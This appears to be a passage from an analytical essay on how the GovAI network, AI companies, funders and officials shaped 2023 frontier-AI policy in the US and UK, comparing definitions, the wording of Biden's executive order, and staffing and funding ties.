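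One of those recommendations resembles a passage in the July paper. Altman wanted the government to support "multi-stakeholder processes" for writing and regularly updating safety standards. Seven weeks later, Anderljung and colleagues used the same phrase to describe how regulators should create and update standards. Four of them listed OpenAI as an affiliation, so one person may have worked on both texts. But "multi-stakeholder" is a common word in policy. Even if the passages are connected, the dates do not show which came first, because the paper was probably in draft when Altman testified.

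Advice given in a meeting leaves no citation, though officials sometimes thank the person who gave it. GO-Science, the British government's science office, thanked more than 50 experts for helping with a paper on frontier AI. A name on such a list shows that officials consulted the person, but not what the person told them or whether the officials took the advice. Anderljung and colleagues thanked Jeremy Howard, though he argued publicly against strict licensing.

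The papers for the British summit have proper references, but these too are mostly for facts. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit, cites only the government's own introduction to the event for its definition of frontier AI. None of its first 90 notes cites GovAI or the July paper, while at least nine name OpenAI as a publisher, mostly for information about its products. Two cite the economist Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the July paper and had a GovAI affiliation, but for his work on how economists can use language models. A simple count of names would therefore include a link to GovAI that had nothing to do with regulation.

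The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named RAND, but not GovAI, among the organisations it would work with. Yet GovAI says it had lent staff to the department that housed the taskforce, so an organisation can evidently advise a department without appearing in its references.

### How "frontier AI" acquired its 2023 meaning

In *Frontier AI* (2023), a post on the Making Science Public blog, Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, looked for the origin of the phrase "frontier AI" in October 2023, shortly before the summit. She began with the Oxford English Dictionary, which had no entry for the phrase but defined the adjective "frontier" as being at the cutting edge of research or technology. One of its examples, from 1955, was about guided missiles.

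Nerlich then searched Nexis, a news database, for "frontier AI" and "frontier artificial intelligence", skimming the results from 2006 onwards. Hundreds were irrelevant, because journalists often call AI the next or final frontier. The phrase itself began to appear around 2018, quite often in Chinese news. In March that year, China Daily reported a minister's plan to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues", and in April CIO magazine called deep learning an example of frontier AI research. In Scopus, a database of academic articles, she found nine results for "frontier AI" and three for "frontier artificial intelligence". The earliest of each dated from 2019, when Chinese researchers were writing about health care and finance.

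In these early uses, the phrase just meant advanced AI. In the next use Nerlich discussed, in the July 2023 paper, it meant models that might be dangerous. Her account skips the years between 2019 and 2023, and neither database covers company blogs or think-tank reports well, though AI specialists might well have used the phrase there first. Some of the paper's co-authors later wrote in Lawfare that they had "introduced the term" for highly capable models that could be dangerous. They may well have introduced that meaning, but the phrase was older.

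The word has since moved back towards its older sense. *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a think-tank memo by Sexton (2026), defined frontier models simply as the most advanced and capable models at a given time. President Trump created a category of "covered frontier models" in Executive Order 14409, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that he authorised the National Security Agency to decide when a system belongs in that category. By 2026 the word was so common that using it did not show that a writer had read any particular paper.

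### Whether OpenAI coined the term

Jack Stilgoe, a British academic who works on the governance of new technologies, wrote in October 2023 that ministers had let the AI industry set the summit's agenda, and that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, asked him for a source. According to Making Science Public, Ó hÉigeartaigh said the first proper definition he could find was in the July paper, which had "a few OpenAI coauthors, but predominantly others", though he understood that people had used the phrase before then.

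Ó hÉigeartaigh was closer to the truth. The phrase was at least five years old, and only four of the paper's 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, the same number that listed GovAI. A fifth author had worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor.

Still, OpenAI's part in the paper by Anderljung and colleagues was larger than the number of OpenAI authors suggests. Two of the six main contributors worked at OpenAI, and the company put the paper on its website the day it came out. GovAI's *How Should Frontier AI Models be Regulated?* names Anderljung and OpenAI's Cullen O'Keefe as the lead authors. O'Keefe was also a research affiliate of GovAI, so the lead authors were not simply one from Oxford and one from industry.

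Observers have credited whichever side they noticed. The law firm briefing *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, from Bristows, traced much of the summit's focus to the July paper but named only OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft among the organisations involved. In their post on GovAI's website, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that having company co-authors would make readers suspect bias towards the companies' interests, and called that suspicion "healthy".

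### The British definitions

The closest match to GovAI's wording appeared in Britain in September 2023, when the government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Small differences between the versions of the definition help show who copied which one.

| Text | Date in 2023 | How it describes frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| July paper, abstract | 6 July | "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety" |
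| July paper, introduction | 6 July | "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety and global security" |
| GovAI's post about the paper | 10 July | "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security" |
| Frontier Model Forum | 26 July | "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" |
| Press release on the taskforce | 7 September | "could pose significant risks to public safety and global security" |
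| Explanation of the taskforce's new name | September | "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security" |
| Government's introduction to the summit | 25 September, updated 31 October | "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" |

The explanation of the new name shares 20 consecutive words with GovAI's post. Those words include "severely threaten", whereas the paper's abstract and introduction have "pose severe risks to". Whoever wrote the explanation almost certainly worked from the post or something copied from it.

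It is less certain that the writer worked for the British government. Nerlich quotes the sentence as part of the government's announcement. But *UK sets up Frontier Taskforce to tackle AI's threats*, a newspaper article by O'Callaghan (2023), uses the same sentence without quotation marks, as O'Callaghan's own explanation of the term. Nerlich also quotes the sentence before it in the article, almost word for word. Nerlich may therefore have been quoting the newspaper, or both may have used the same government text.

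The trade website Security on Screen reprinted the 7 September press release without the sentence, and the taskforce's progress report of the same day does not define frontier AI. Press releases often end with notes for journalists that reprints leave out, so officials could still have written the sentence there. But a reporter who needed to explain the term could also have looked it up on GovAI's website.

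The press release itself matches the July paper more loosely. Its phrase about risks to "public safety and global security" is close to wording in the paper's introduction. Officials could have found that phrase through CNAS rather than GovAI, since CNAS had published the same definition on 6 July in an excerpt by Anderljung, Barnhart and Korinek (2023). Ministers told the UK Parliament that the renaming acknowledged the taskforce's role in "evaluating risk at the frontier of AI".

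The UK government chose a different definition for the summit, based on a model's capability rather than its potential danger. The wording in its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), is closer to the Frontier Model Forum's than to GovAI's. Anderljung and colleagues had avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because European legislators were using it in another sense.

Officials wrote that they had built on the definitions of "various civil society and corporate actors", without naming any. In the same document, they credited Stanford University's definition of a foundation model, so they were willing to name a source when they borrowed an entire definition. GovAI may still have influenced them, because the July paper also suggested looking at models that advanced the state of the art as a practical way to find potentially dangerous ones. But on wording alone, the companies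 are the more likely source of the final British definition.

### The dangers listed in Biden's order

The American order has a better-documented match with the July paper. NTIA, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications, reproduces the order's list of dangers in a later report. Parts of it are very close to examples that Anderljung and colleagues had given:

| Danger | July paper | Executive order |
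|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "a non-expert to design and synthesize" biological or chemical weapons | "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" such weapons, or radiological or nuclear ones |
| Cyberattacks | "offensive cyber capabilities", with a footnote on "automation of vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | "offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" |
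| Loss of control | "through means of deception and obfuscation" | "through means of deception or obfuscation" |

The three dangers appear in the same sequence in both texts, though the paper also lists disinformation and the order does not. The last match is the most telling because of its wording. Many people worried that AI systems might deceive their users, but most English speakers would write "by means of", and few would add "obfuscation". The people who drafted the order very probably used the July paper, an earlier draft of it or another text that shared its wording. These matches are much stronger evidence of a connection than the figure of 10^26.

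The wording does not show who brought it to the White House. RAND's staff supplied drafts and could have taken the list from the paper. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes another possible route. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and CNAS held workshops that summer on how the law should define frontier AI, with technical help from Microsoft and OpenAI staff. In notes on the order, CNAS (2023) described the three dangers as potential risks to national security, so a reader who did not know the July paper might have credited the list to security experts.

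Another apparent match does not connect the order with GovAI. The order covers a model that is "trained on broad data; generally uses self-supervision", according to the law firm Covington's summary, *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). Anderljung and colleagues used almost the same words in a footnote, but they were quoting an earlier definition of foundation models by Stanford researchers, which the White House could have used directly. The list of dangers might also have an earlier source, but none has been found, and Anderljung and colleagues did not present those phrases as quotations.

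### Why a shared sentence counts for more than a shared idea

Some made-up numbers show how much the kind of match matters. Suppose that before comparing any texts, someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a certain politician or official drew on GovAI's work, directly or at second hand.

The person then finds that an official's text contains a 20-word definition almost identical to GovAI's. People who borrow often rephrase, so the chance of such a close match might be only 30 per cent if the official did draw on GovAI. If the official wrote independently, it might be 1 in 10,000. The first chance is 3,000 times the second, so the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 750 to 1, a probability of 99.9 per cent. Even if the chance of coincidence were 1 in 100, the probability would still be about 88 per cent.

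Now suppose the only match is that a senator and GovAI's researchers both proposed licensing. A senator who drew on GovAI might have a 60 per cent chance of proposing it, and one who didn't might have a 30 per cent chance, because licensing is a familiar way to regulate. The first chance is only twice the second, so the odds that the senator drew on GovAI rise from 1:4 to 1:2, and the probability from 20 per cent to 33 per cent. Cruz's comparison of the order with Alstott's testimony has the same weakness, because it mostly matches subjects rather than sentences.

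Matching words are equally likely whether someone copied from GovAI's website or from a newspaper that had copied it, so the calculation cannot distinguish the two routes. An email, a dated draft or a small change in the wording might show which one was taken. "Severely threaten" is one such change. It points to GovAI's post rather than the paper, but it could also have come from a later copy of the post.

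### Borrowed definitions and borrowed policies

A government that has already decided on a policy still has to define what the policy covers, and may copy a definition to save time. The British government announced its taskforce in April 2023, before GovAI published its definition, and when it renamed the taskforce in September, it did not introduce the compulsory reporting or licensing that Anderljung and colleagues had discussed.

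In the American order, the list of dangers helped define the models that concerned the government, but the interim compute threshold determined which ones companies had to report. Matheny had already proposed such a threshold. Anderljung and colleagues had written that their own definition was not precise enough to use in regulation.

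## What staffing and funding links show

The drafters of Biden's order very probably used the July paper or a text that shared its wording, but nobody has shown who brought it to the White House. Career histories can narrow down who could have done so. They also show that many people worked for more than one of the candidate groups. Someone might work at GovAI one year, at OpenAI a few years later and then for a government, so how much credit Oxford deserves depends on whom one counts as part of its network.

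### The authors of the July paper

"Frontier AI Regulation" lists its 24 authors' affiliations on the title page. Four listed GovAI: Anderljung, Anton Korinek, Jonas Schuett and Robert Trager. They are the core group, although only Schuett listed no other affiliation. Korinek and Trager were also at American universities, and GovAI says its core team includes academics it does not officially employ.

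Five more authors had earlier ties to GovAI. Its annual reports are good evidence of these ties because GovAI wrote them years before the argument about the 2023 agenda. Its report for 2019 gave Miles Brundage's affiliation as "GovAI & OpenAI". A year later, GovAI listed Brundage, Cullen O'Keefe and Tantum Collins (listed as Teddy) as affiliates, and welcomed Joslyn Barnhart as a visiting senior research fellow. The fifth, Jade Leung, had helped to found GovAI. By July 2023, Brundage, O'Keefe and Leung were at OpenAI, Barnhart was at Google DeepMind and Collins was at Harvard.

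The widest definition of an Oxford link includes close collaborators. The July paper was itself a collaboration with GovAI, so counting it would make all 24 authors Oxford-linked and the definition useless. Even without it, four more authors had worked with GovAI's researchers. Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin had co-written the 2023 reply to the British compute review, Tim Fist had written an article with GovAI's Lennart Heim on how Chinese firms evaded the chip controls, and DeepMind's Lewis Ho had led a 2023 paper that GovAI lists among its own outputs. Gillian Hadfield and Yonadav Shavit qualify only through a shared funder. Both had worked with OpenAI, which received a grant in 2017 from Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder.

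| Width | Authors it adds | Running total, of 24 | Running total, of the six main contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Anderljung, Korinek, Schuett, Trager | 4 | 2 |
| Alumni | Barnhart, Brundage, Collins, Leung, O'Keefe | 9 | 5 |
| Wider network | Avin, Fist, Hadfield, Ho, Shavit, Whittlestone | 15 | 6 |

The alumni figure is the least certain. In 2020 GovAI had nine core researchers and a network of 21 affiliates and collaborators, and many of the affiliates had jobs elsewhere. If only former staff and visiting fellows count as alumni, the total falls from nine to six. O'Keefe was apparently still an affiliate when the paper came out, so he could belong in the core instead.

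Whittlestone's case shows how arbitrary the network's outer edge is. She came to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) from two research centres at Cambridge, according to the biography that CLTR published when she joined. Her first degree, in mathematics and philosophy, was from Oxford, but that does not make her an alumna of FHI or GovAI. GovAI's *Team* page listed her as an affiliate in 2026, which does not establish whether she was one in 2023. She is counted here because she wrote with GovAI's researchers, and by the same reasoning they could be counted as part of a Cambridge network.

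The last column of the table gives the most support to an Oxford origin. Five of the six people who did most to shape the paper had a present or past position at GovAI, compared with four of the other 18. Three of the four authors who listed OpenAI also had a GovAI background, so OpenAI's contribution was not wholly separate from GovAI's. But Leung had left GovAI by the end of 2020, and Brundage was already at OpenAI in 2019. By 2023 both had worked at OpenAI for years, and the ideas they contributed may have come more from colleagues there than from Oxford.

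The number of authors is also an unreliable measure of support, since Anderljung and colleagues warned that, in so large a group, being listed did not mean an author endorsed every claim. Some authors contributed detailed comments or took part in a workshop. The acknowledgements include people from an equally mixed set of organisations, among them GovAI's founder Allan Dafoe, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Paul Scharre of CNAS, and Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy.

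### The people OpenAI thanked

"Governance of superintelligence", a May 2023 post by OpenAI's founders, names six people in its acknowledgements. Three of them had been connected with GovAI.

Leung had the closest connection. She finished an Oxford doctorate in 2019 on how control over aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography had shifted as each technology matured, and what that might mean for AI. GovAI's *Jade Leung* profile says she was its head of research and partnerships while it was part of Oxford's FHI, and later OpenAI's governance lead. She then became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, as the AI Safety Institute is now called, and an adviser to the prime minister.

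Brundage had been both an OpenAI employee and a GovAI affiliate. In 2020 he was first author of a report, led by OpenAI researchers, on how outsiders could verify developers' claims about their AI systems. GovAI counted three of its own researchers and six of its affiliates among the 59 authors. So the two organisations were working together on oversight of AI companies three years before the Senate hearing.

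Helen Toner was a GovAI affiliate in 2020 while working at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and was on GovAI's advisory board by May 2024. She was also on OpenAI's board when the post appeared, which is enough to explain why OpenAI's founders showed her a draft. The other three, Anna Makanju, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, all worked at OpenAI. None of them appears in GovAI's reports for 2019 and 2020.

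An acknowledgement does not show what anyone suggested, but GovAI alumni cannot have given Altman the idea of a regulator, because he had called for one in 2015, before GovAI existed. They could have given him the idea of a compute threshold, since in 2015 he had proposed a checkpoint without saying how to measure it. Leung and Brundage both co-wrote the July paper, which includes such a threshold. But engineers at OpenAI had long measured training by the amount of computation, and any of them could also have suggested the threshold.

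### Matheny and Buchanan

Jason Matheny's history is at least as mixed as Leung's. According to OECD's short biography, *Jason Matheny*, he worked for Oxford University before joining IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, which he later directed. The biography does not name his department. If it was FHI, he counts as an alumnus; otherwise, only the widest definition covers him. Either way, he left before GovAI began.

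He then founded CSET, served in Biden's White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and took over RAND the following month. In September 2023, a month before Biden signed the order, he became one of the five members of Anthropic's new Long-Term Benefit Trust. RAND said it had reviewed the position for conflicts of interest and called him a "financially disinterested trustee".

Matheny can count as a security official, an Oxford researcher or an associate of an AI company. The first description fits his 2023 testimony best. He talked about stolen models, weapons and chips, which he had worked on at IARPA, on the national AI commission and in the White House, all after his job at Oxford. His time at Oxford may still have shaped his interest in catastrophic risks.

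Ben Buchanan's connection with Oxford is weaker. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on government documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They showed that Matheny had hired Buchanan from CSET, where Buchanan directed a project on AI and cybersecurity, to help the administration with AI policy. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it each month.

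The documents show that the government bore the cost of Buchanan's pay from Georgetown. This matters because Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding, so Georgetown's payments to Buchanan could otherwise look like the foundation paying a White House official. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

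GovAI did not list Buchanan as an affiliate in its 2019 or 2020 report, though the 2020 report listed three of his CSET colleagues. He is linked to Oxford only in the broadest sense, through those colleagues and CSET's donor. The newspaper's account of the documents covers his hiring and pay, and the policy it connects with him is the restriction on chip exports. Someone in his position could well have worked on the 2023 order, but the terms of his employment are not evidence of what he wrote.

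### Open Philanthropy's grants

The foundation behind many of these links gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico described the foundation's main grants in October 2023 in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | Work on AI safety |
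| CSET | Before its launch in 2019 | $55 million | To found the centre |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | To continue its work |
| Horizon's first fellows | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | Training and salaries |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity |

CNAS also received several grants, including one in 2020 for the work of Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI. Open Philanthropy provided much of GovAI's funding. GovAI spent $3.9 million in 2023, about a quarter of the total RAND received from two grants that spring.

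The same foundation funded GovAI and RAND, but neither funded the other. If their proposals were similar because the foundation chose to support people who held such views, the foundation has a better claim to the credit than GovAI. It had also published its own policy proposals.

The foundation was close to the companies too. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, Muehlhauser sat on its board, and Karnofsky was married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Funding and personal ties therefore link Oxford to Anthropic or RAND in two steps, but they can be traced just as easily from Anthropic back to Oxford, so they don't show who influenced whom.

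Open Philanthropy gave RAND two grants for Matheny to spend at his discretion. The first came in April 2023, the month in which he asked senators for a reporting rule and his colleague Jeff Alstott circulated a licensing proposal. It seems more likely that the foundation gave the money because it knew Matheny's views than that he changed them to get it. In his testimony of 8 March, he had already recommended that officials consider regulating AI and tracking its hardware, and Open Philanthropy had funded the centre he founded since before its launch.

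The three think tanks defended their independence. RAND's spokesman said it had "strict guidelines" to stop any funder from influencing its analysis, and that the $15.5 million had no bearing on its recommendations. CSET said it chose its own research projects and recommendations, and CNAS said it took no institutional positions. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said many of the people it funded on AI policy did not particularly share its worries about catastrophe. He denied that financial interests motivated the foundation, its funders or those it supported. OpenAI declined to comment on its ties to the foundation.

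These replies deal mainly with whether the donor told people what to think. A foundation can also affect policy by paying people who already agree with it to work full time on a subject, and their views will then turn up more often in testimony and meetings. On this account, RAND wrote its own proposals but might have had fewer people to write them without Open Philanthropy's grants.

### Horizon fellows in the Senate

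Politico's best-known finding concerned the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical backgrounds and pays them to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer's three partners on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal's Horizon fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other past or present fellows were at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on two congressional committees that dealt with AI, and at RAND and CSET.

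Horizon does have a link to Oxford through Remco Zwetsloot, its co-founder and director, who joined GovAI as a doctoral researcher in 2019 and was one of its affiliates the next year. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said he had worked for OpenAI as a contractor for a few months and then helped to launch CSET, where he found that people who understood the technology had no way into government. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to support a trial fellowship.

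Most of the fellows came from outside FHI and GovAI. Open Philanthropy published biographies of the 15 people in the first class, who began their placements in the summer of 2022. Two had been at FHI or GovAI, and both went to think tanks. The two who went to Congress were Max Katz and Julia Pan. Katz, an astrophysicist from the chip company Nvidia, joined Heinrich's office. Pan, who had helped start-ups sell technology to the government, joined the staff of a Senate subcommittee on space and science. Their biographies don't mention FHI or GovAI.

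None of the 15 had come from OpenAI either, so Blumenthal's fellow must have belonged to a later class. If that class also started in the summer, the fellow arrived after the 16 May hearing, but possibly in time to work on the licensing framework that Blumenthal and Hawley published in September. As a former OpenAI employee, the fellow would be a link to the companies at least as much as to Oxford.

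Politico's reporters got several replies:

- Zwetsloot said the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". Horizon did not select people for their belief in long-term AI risks or direct them to particular offices, he said. He did not answer when asked how much of its current money came from Open Philanthropy.
- Levine said the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, even while Zwetsloot was still running the programme as its consultant.
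- Heinrich's office said that he decided his own policy and that senior staff always supervised his fellow. Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". Rounds's office did not respond.
- Blumenthal's office would not discuss its fellow's work.

Horizon denies that it selects people for their beliefs, but Open Philanthropy said in a document updated in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, it said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. The foundation also said on its website that fellows would take part in "drafting legislation", so it expected them to do more than explain the technology.

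Later evidence supports both sides. The Washington Examiner separately reported that Good Ventures, another organisation run by Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. It also counted nine placements in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones, and mentioned fellows who had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Matheny had once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

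A rough comparison between Senate offices gives little support to the idea that Horizon fellows brought licensing to the Senate. Politico named no Horizon fellow in the offices of Hawley, Lindsey Graham or Elizabeth Warren, yet all three senators were working on some kind of licensing plan by June 2023, so a senator evidently did not need a Horizon fellow to think of licensing. Heinrich, Rounds and Young all had fellows, but their group left most of the drafting to committees. Four offices with fellows are too few to settle the matter, and someone could have briefed Hawley's staff from outside.

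### Why a link is weak evidence of influence

People with the same background often disagreed about these policies. In 2019 Leung, Dafoe and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer of GovAI argued that export controls were a poor tool for a technology like AI unless governments used them carefully, and at best a niche one. Three years later Buchanan, who is Oxford-linked under the widest definition, helped design the controls on AI chips.

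Licensing divided the network in the same way. Scharre and Matheny, who both had Open Philanthropy's backing, supported it. Clark, whose company had an Open Philanthropy official on its board, tweeted in June 2023 that licensing "looks like picking winners". Similarly, Zwetsloot said some former employees of the large AI companies had become quite critical of those companies.

Selection makes the direction of influence hard to determine. People who already worry about advanced AI are more likely to apply to GovAI, accept a fellowship or win a grant. If one of them later recommends a reporting rule, GovAI may have persuaded them to support it, or may have hired them because they were already inclined to. The Washington Examiner made this point about Buchanan and Matheny, noting that donors often back people who already agree with them. Separating the two explanations would require evidence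 of what these people thought before they joined, and nobody has published that for most of them.

Links are also common in a field this small. Two of the 15 people in the first class of fellows had been at FHI or GovAI. If a White House team of five were drawn at random from a pool with that proportion, the chance that at least one member had such a background would be about 51 per cent. Among the July paper's 24 authors the proportion was nine in 24, which would raise the chance to about 90 per cent. Neither group is a fair sample of the people who worked on AI policy, and GovAI helped to assemble the second. But the arithmetic shows why one should expect an alumnus on a drafting team whether or not Oxford's ideas had any effect.

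Heim's move from GovAI to lead work at RAND came too late to explain what Matheny proposed. Heim was still signing submissions as a GovAI researcher on 7 July 2023, after Matheny had given all three of his testimonies. The move appears to link the Oxford researchers directly to the organisation that helped to draft the order, and Heim could have advised RAND informally before he left GovAI.

Two Horizon fellows attended the first of Schumer's closed forums in September 2023, and Politico found them in photographs. The photographs place them near senators and company chiefs, but don't show that they wrote any legislative text. They may have drafted questions for their senators or taken notes.

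### Evidence that a person carried an idea into a text

The most useful evidence would be a series of dated drafts. Suppose a senator's draft bill from June had no compute threshold, a fellow joined the office in July, and a draft from August contained a threshold in the fellow's tracked changes. If the new clause also repeated an unusual phrase from a paper the fellow had worked on, the fellow almost certainly brought it into the bill. The case would be weaker if a lobbyist had sent the office the same paper between the two drafts.

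If drafts are unavailable, an email that sent specific wording to the person who wrote the final text would be almost as useful. So would independent accounts from several people who worked on the text, if they had no reason to flatter the person they credited. Someone's own claim to have written a clause is weaker evidence, as is a denial from an office that doesn't want to share the credit.

By this standard, RAND's acknowledged role in drafting the order is the best evidence discussed here. No comparable evidence has emerged about Leung's role in OpenAI's post or the work of Blumenthal's fellow. The documents released in 2026 show that freedom-of-information requests can reveal the terms on which an official was hired. The drafts of section 4 of the order and the accompanying emails could show who supplied the list of dangers that closely matches the July paper.

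## Whether the agenda would have appeared without the Oxford network

Even a complete set of drafts and emails would show only who put which words into Biden's order, not what the White House would have done if GovAI had never existed. The best indirect evidence is when each group first made its proposals and how governments responded to similar pressures in other places and years.

The answer depends on how widely the network is defined. Without the staff of FHI and GovAI, Matheny could still have asked senators for a reporting rule in April 2023, and RAND could still have helped to draft the order. The widest definition also includes Matheny, Alstott, Whittlestone and the grants that supported much of this work in Washington. Asking whether the agenda would have appeared without all of them is close to asking whether it would have appeared without the people who proposed it. The answer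 is less obvious for the narrower question about FHI, GovAI and their former staff.

### The case for parallel origin

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, GovAI's history of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), reports that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by early 2023. GPT-4 followed in March. Ministers and senators could now try the technology themselves, so they no longer needed a researcher to tell them what it could do. Tech Policy Press' *Senate Hearing Addressing the National Security Implications of AI* records a senator saying that generative models had changed what AI meant for society, politics and security because they were "both publicly accessible and incredibly capable".

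If the agenda had parallel origins, each group drew on what it already knew. Senators who had wanted to license social media companies proposed licences for AI companies. OpenAI already tested its models, and GovAI's researchers had been studying computing power. Matheny told senators on 8 March, six days before GPT-4 came out, that the companies driving AI often worked outside the government's security frameworks and that most of the expertise needed to assess AI was in the private sector. An official who saw the problem that way would probably not have needed a research paper to conclude that companies should report what they were doing.

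The Senate hearing of 16 May fits this account fairly well. *Oversight of AI*, a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, reports that senators and witnesses generally agreed that AI needed regulation but differed on how and how much. Shared alarm would produce that pattern. If they had all been working from one source, their remedies would probably have been more alike.

The claim that different groups arrived at the agenda independently is less convincing for its details. Alarm about GPT-4 can explain why several groups wanted tests, but not why Biden's order repeats the July paper's odd phrase about "means of deception" almost word for word.

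### The earliest statements by each group

These are the earliest dated statements found for each group. Some are only loose matches for the proposals of 2023, as the entries indicate.

| Part | Oxford-linked researchers | Company leaders | Congress | Security experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of frontier models | 6 July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues | 21 July 2023, the White House pledges | September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley | 6 July 2023, CNAS, from the same paper |
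| Dangerous-capability evaluation | May 2023, GovAI's expert survey | March 2023, OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 | 16 May 2023, Blumenthal, on testing in general | 22 June 2023, Matheny |
| Reporting | 2022, Whittlestone and colleagues (widest definition); about March 2023, with GovAI co-authors | March 2015, Altman, on capabilities | 16 May 2023, Blumenthal, on known risks | 19 April 2023, Matheny |
| Licensing | About March 2023, as a future possibility | 16 May 2023, Altman | September 2022, Graham, for social media; 16 May 2023 for AI | By July 2023, Matheny; Alstott privately in April |
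| Compute thresholds | 5 August 2022, Heim and Anderljung, for the principle | 24 February 2023, OpenAI | None found | 19 April 2023, Matheny |
| State testing bodies | 7 July 2023, Schuett and colleagues | March 2015, Altman, as a regulator | 16 May 2023, Blumenthal, on independent laboratories | 22 June 2023, Matheny, on money for NIST |

The Oxford researchers were most clearly first on compute thresholds, which Heim and Anderljung wrote about six months before OpenAI and eight months before Matheny. Company leaders were first to report testing a model for dangerous capabilities, and Altman suggested showing regulators what AI systems could do, seven years before anyone else in the table did. Congress was first on licences for technology companies, but not for AI models. The security experts were not clearly first on anything.

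Yet RAND's staff had a usable version of the reporting rule and helped draft the order, which mattered more than who had thought of the rule first. Altman's 2015 post, by contrast, came years before the other proposals, but there is little sign that anyone in government acted on it. Even then he was not obviously the first to call for regulation, since Dataconomy's headline, *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015), presented him as joining others.

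If ChatGPT prompted all the groups to speak, the order in which they spoke may show only who was better prepared or quicker to publish, not who influenced the others. The dates are more useful as hoop tests, which can rule claims out but not confirm them. Even then, a private document can change the apparent sequence, as Alstott's licensing plan did for Altman's testimony.

Public statements could spread beyond the network. Defense Daily reported Matheny's proposal to use the Defense Production Act, so an official could have learned of it without knowing anyone at RAND.

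### Britain between March and November 2023

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and concentrated on how people used it. By November the government was hosting a summit on the dangers of the most advanced models. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already out when the white paper appeared, which weakens the simple explanation that they frightened ministers into changing course. The government had considered large language models in the paper and concluded that it would be "premature to take specific regulatory action" about them.

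Between the white paper and June, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit, the main change was in what people were telling him. No clearly more capable model arrived in that time. Around the time of the white paper, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that had helped fund research at FHI, published the pause letter that Marcus signed. Its signatories also wanted new regulators, certification and rules on liability for harm. The Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter in Parliament when arguing that companies should have to show their systems were safe.

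Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had put money into Anthropic, signed the letter. In April he published a Financial Times essay warning about a race to build "God-like AI". He wrote, "We are not powerless to slow down this race", in a passage that Ritchie and colleagues quote. In June the government put him in charge of its Foundation Model Taskforce.

The heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Sunak in May. Ritchie and colleagues report that the three executives discussed the risk of human extinction with him and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had already proposed a global summit in London, but on the ethical use of AI, and the committee's members thought fears of superintelligent machines were exaggerated.

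Based on this sequence, the companies and campaigners deserve more credit than GovAI. GovAI's own staff, including Anderljung, gave this account, and they had some reason to mention any part their colleagues played in the decision. They may have preferred to be discreet, but they describe the company chiefs' meeting in enough detail for others to check.

Alternatively, GPT-4 may have been the main cause, with a delayed effect. Civil servants take months to write a white paper, so they had probably written most of this one before GPT-4 came out. The letter and the essay were reactions to the new models. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said that groups like his had been petitioning the government for years and that he was not sure they had got any better at it.

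GovAI and its collaborators had a better opportunity to influence what the summit was about. In an August 2023 update, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience said it had presented the July paper at 10 Downing Street to the prime minister's AI advisers and senior officials. It was also arranging for Whittlestone to work in the technology department one day a week. Both came after Sunak had announced the summit, but before the government said in September that the summit would focus on frontier AI. A government spokesperson denied that the effective altruism movement had shaped the policy.

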